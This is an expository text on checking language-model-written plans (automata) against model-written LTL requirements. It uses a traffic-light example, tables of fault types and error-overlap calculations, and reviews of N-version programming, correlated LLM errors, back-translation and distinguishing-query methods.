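One example uses the instruction "Wait until the light is green, then go" with the simple traffic light and two controllers from the beginning. Controller A goes while the light is green, and controller B goes one step later, when the light is yellow.

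| Fault | Automaton | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two texts disagree | B | G(go → green) | fails at yellow |
| Deadlock | A without a transition for red | no deadlock | fails at the first step |
| Unreachable goal | waits for a green arrow, which this light does not have | F go | fails with an endless run |
| Wrong order | goes, then waits for green | (¬go) U green | fails at the first step |
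| Shared misreading | B | (¬go) U green | passes |
| Missing requirement | A, with a pedestrian in front of the car | none about pedestrians | passes |
| Proposition with the wrong meaning | A, with "green" taken from the pedestrians' light | G(go → green) | passes |

The shared misreading comes from the word "until". A driver understands that the light must be green when the car moves off. Read literally, the instruction only requires the car to wait for the first green, after which it may go at any time. A language model that reads it this way could write both controller B and the requirement (¬go) U green. B meets this requirement even though it drives off at yellow. A vacuity check would not catch the error, because both the light and the action affect the verdict. If the requirement came from a traffic code that allows cars to enter only on green, it would be G(go → green), and B would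 fail.

Every formula on the list can be correct even when a requirement is missing. A second author helps only if they think of the missing case, such as pedestrians. A proposition with the wrong meaning is even harder to find, because the automaton and the formula are both correct as written and the error is in how they relate to the world. Jha and colleagues, whose work Newcomb and Ochoa review, address a related problem, the connection between code and a model of it. They have a language model write a program, a NuSMV model of the program, and an explicit map between their elements that a person can inspect.

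Unlike the other detectable faults, deadlock can be found without a formula about the task. PAT, the model checker in PAT-Agent, has a built-in test for whether every reachable state has an outgoing transition, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted the instruction.

### How often a pass is wrong

Suppose a language model gets 20 percent of automata wrong and 20 percent of requirements wrong. The number of wrong passes depends on how these errors overlap.

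| Share of all tasks | Independent errors | 60% of automaton errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Only one wrong | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both wrong, in the same way | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| **Passes** | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| **Wrong passes, as a share of passes** | 3% | 14% |

If errors are independent, both texts are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the tasks, and the table assumes that the two errors are the same in half of these tasks. In the other column, the texts share an error in 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the tasks, and the remaining errors never fall on the same task. Both columns assume that every other mismatch fails the check.

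Without any check, 20 percent of the automata would be wrong. Checking against requirements from the same model therefore still helps, but much less than checking against independent ones. Shared errors also raise the pass rate from 66 to 84 percent, so an engineer who switches to requirements written by the same model could mistake the increase for better plans.

The assumption about mismatches is optimistic, because correct requirements may not cover every fault. If they miss 30 percent of the faults that only the automaton has, another 4.8 percent of tasks pass wrongly in the independent case, and the share of passes that are wrong rises from 3 to almost 10 percent. With shared errors, that share rises from 14 to about 17 percent. Gaps in the requirements can therefore be about as harmful as a lack of independence.

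Automatic repair changes the result more. Suppose a loop revises each automaton until it passes, always succeeds, and never changes the requirement. The loop fixes a wrong automaton when the requirement is right, but it also changes a correct automaton to fit a wrong requirement. Every automaton then passes, and 20 percent are wrong because 20 percent of the requirements are wrong, whether or not the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because a correct automaton already passes a requirement that is merely too weak, so the loop doesn't change it. But with requirements of this quality, the loop can undo most of the improvement from the check.

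### Evidence that errors are shared

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a language model makes the same mistake in a task automaton and in its requirement, so the 60 percent above is only an illustration. The closest evidence comes from different programmers who wrote code from the same specification.

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

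The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. In another shared fault, programmers forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees.

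Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested and which they had revised. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

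Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Even among pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

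Many agents made the same mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but clearer instructions alone would probably not remove geometric errors like this one.

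Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The vote could not remove the shared fault, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Comparing an automaton with a requirement has the same limitation, because it exposes only mistakes that appear in just one of them.

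Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. They compared how much a three-way vote helped with how much it would have helped if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| same model | 27% |
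| different models | 44% |
| same prompting strategy | 41% |
| different prompting strategies | 44% |

Changing the model produced some of the gain, but less than half. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that wording the prompts for the plan and the requirement differently would not help much either. Failures also coincided more often on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what a problem allows, and these are the cases where model checking is most useful. The problems had precise specifications with a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity played little part. Everyday instructions are easier to misread and might produce more shared errors.

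### Being wrong in the same way

In the calculation above, half of the double errors coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured similar agreement on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. One half is therefore a reasonable guess, although it may not carry over to formulas. A formula can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which would make agreement rarer, but many models can make the same natural misreading, such as that of "until".

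Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests, regardless of what wrong output they produced. Good models may share fewer failures but still make the same mistake on the hardest questions.

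Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much the text of two models' answers had in common by compressing it together, after allowing for how often each character occurred. On ten other benchmarks, pairs with less in common chose the same wrong answers less often. The rate above chance was 0.086 for the most different pairs and 0.167 for the most similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference (0.139 and 0.141).

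This measure could help an engineer choose a second model, but the link is weak (rank correlation −0.22). Even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These results again come from multiple-choice and numerical answers, so the measure would need a separate test on requirements.

### How faithful are the translations?

The other unknown in the calculation is how often a requirement is wrong, which depends heavily on the text it was translated from. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a two-stage translation system matched the expected LTL formula exactly in 94.5 to 96.7 percent of cases on three academic benchmarks. The benchmark sentences are short and regular, with placeholders for the propositions, so the system could not confuse one traffic light with another. However, exact matching counts true U go as wrong when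 the expected formula is F go, even though the two are equivalent, so the true accuracy could be higher.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used 15 harder sentences, all requirements from seven real software documents. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the 450 formulas by hand. They also wrote their own formula for each requirement, but used it only as a guide because the sentences often allowed several correct formulas. They conclude that current models are good enough to help a person translate requirements.

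One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If two of a model's five formulas are correct, pass@1 is 40 percent and pass@3 is 90 percent. The higher figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct formula, which is the original problem. Another measure, self-consistency, is the share of matching pairs among the five formulas. Five copies of the same wrong formula would score 100 percent, so agreement among one model's answers is weak evidence that its interpretation is right.

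A model can also write valid logic that means the wrong thing. Newcomb and Ochoa report in their review that language models generally do well on the syntax of formal models but have trouble with the meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026), which uses small models, scores syntax and meaning separately and lists ambiguous requirements for which the generated formula differed from the expected one. In such cases the fault may lie in the requirement's wording, and only the person who wrote it can say which formula they meant.

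### Arguments for and against using the same model

There is a reasonable case for letting one model write both the plan and the requirements, because planning a right turn and stating a rule about right turns are different tasks. A model may omit the step of looking at the traffic again from its plan but still write the rule that nobody should turn in front of a car. The plan then fails verification, which shows a person where to look. In the 60 percent example, 16 percent of the tasks fail, and each failure comes from a mistake in one of the two texts. Without model-written requirements, someone who can't write temporal logic may be unable to check the plan at all.

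*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this division of labour. One language-model agent translates a description of a control problem into code for a program that designs controllers, and another looks for mismatches between the code and the description. On problems where a vehicle or machine has to reach a target and avoid obstacles, the success rate was 80 percent, compared with 20 percent for language models used directly. That gain includes the benefit of the control-design program, so it does not measure the effect of the second agent alone.

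The argument against relying on such a pass is that it gives no evidence about errors shared by the plan and the requirements, yet users are likely to read it as proof that the plan is safe. Misreadings are also more likely than careless mistakes to be shared. A model that omits a check from its plan may still include it in the rule, but one that interprets "until" as "until the first time" will probably do so in both places. Model checking is therefore better at finding careless mistakes than misreadings, which are the errors users most need to know about.

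On balance, checking an automaton against requirements written by the same language model is worth doing to find faults, provided that a person decides what to do about each failure. A pass is poor evidence that the automaton is safe, and how much that evidence improves depends on where the requirements come from.

### Rulebooks and a second model

Rules from a traffic code, manual or standard have the advantage that the people who wrote them never saw the plan. Such documents can also contain rules that the user would not have thought of, so they help with missing requirements as well as misreadings. As a small example, the instructions for restarting a modem included waiting periods that GPT-3's plan had left out. No experiment seems to have directly compared rulebooks with other sources.

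If the model that wrote the plan also turns the rulebook into formulas, it can repeat its misreadings. A person can make mistakes too, such as the extra negation in the 2024 stop-sign requirement, but those mistakes are less likely to match the ones in the plan. Knight and Leveson describe a stricter method that Ramamoorthy and colleagues used for software. Ramamoorthy's group had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. The same could be done with two sets of LTL formulas.

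If no rulebook exists, a second language model is easy to add. Evidence from programming suggests that this helps moderately, and that a different model helps more than a different prompt. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared slightly more errors, so a model from another company is the better choice. Even then, the two models are not independent, and both may leave out the same requirement.

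### Back-translation and expected outcomes

In back-translation, a language model turns the formula back into a sentence, and someone compares it with the original. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested this method on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed. Two methods that compared the sentence directly with the formula agreed with experts in 92.8 and 94.4 percent of 400 cases, while back-translation agreed in 99.5 percent. Of 634 formulas that the whole system accepted, experts judged 629 correct.

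These results are strong, but they depend on the restatement being more explicit than the original. A language model might translate (¬go) U green as "The car does not go until the light is green," which is accurate but hides the problem by repeating the ambiguous word "until." The restatement "After the first green, the car may go at any time, even on red" would reveal it. An engineer can ask for restatements that describe what the formula permits as well as what it forbids.

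In the same paper, people also read the restatements and either accepted them or wrote a new version of the requirement. They accepted a formula within ten rounds in 202 of 280 sessions (72 percent) and wrote an average of 3.6 inputs per session.

A user can also state the expected result of each check in advance, as in PAT-Agent by Zuo and colleagues. Suppose the user adds the property "the car can go while the light is yellow" and marks it invalid. Controller B would fail this check even if the model had misread the main instruction. An expected "invalid" also exposes a translation so weak that every controller satisfies it, since the checker would return "valid". But a language model still translates the property, and the user has to think of the yellow-light case. Zuo and colleagues' experiments do not show how many errors this feature caught.

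### Runs that distinguish two readings

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. If two candidate requirements, φ and ψ, differ, some run satisfies one and violates the other. To find such a run, the engineer uses a model checker to test φ ↔ ψ in a model that permits every run. Any counterexample is a run on which the two disagree, and if there is none, they mean the same.

For G(go → green) and (¬go) U green, this run is enough:

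| Step | Light | Action | G(go → green) | (¬go) U green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | none | | |
| 1 | green | none | | already met |
| 2 | yellow | go | violated | |

The user only has to say whether the car may start moving at yellow. Answering "no" rules out the misreading, and nobody has to explain temporal logic to the user.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds a complete method from such questions. Its program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples so far. It compares its current best formula with another, finds a run on which they differ, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. It then removes every formula that contradicts the answer.

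In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula required only that a delivery follow every pickup. The user eliminated it by rejecting the run "pick up, pick up, deliver". The program found the intended formula after 16 questions with a plain-language hint from the user, and after 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas. The program identified all of them, from up to 5.1 million candidates, when it compared every rival. It needed an average of 6.2 questions after ten initial examples, or 2.5 if it showed only runs that were possible in the environment. Since the program lists the formulas systematically, the correct reading is among them even if no language model would have proposed it. Earlier work by Gavran and colleagues, which Roy and Huang discuss, started from a smaller set of candidates based on one example run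 and a description. That set could leave out the correct formula. The same risk arises if a language model supplies the candidates, because no run can distinguish two formulas that share the same misreading.

Roy and Huang tested the method with a simulated user who always answered correctly. A person who gets 5 percent of the answers wrong has a 44 percent chance of answering 16 questions without a mistake, and a single wrong answer removes the intended formula. Asking some questions twice would help catch such mistakes. The method uses formulas about finite runs, so it does not cover endless runs, such as a light that stays red forever.

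The questions use only the propositions in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary does not include pedestrians, no run can show one, and the user has no chance to object. If "green" comes from the pedestrians' light, a run that lists "green, go" looks correct, and the user would have to see the camera images behind it to notice the mistake.
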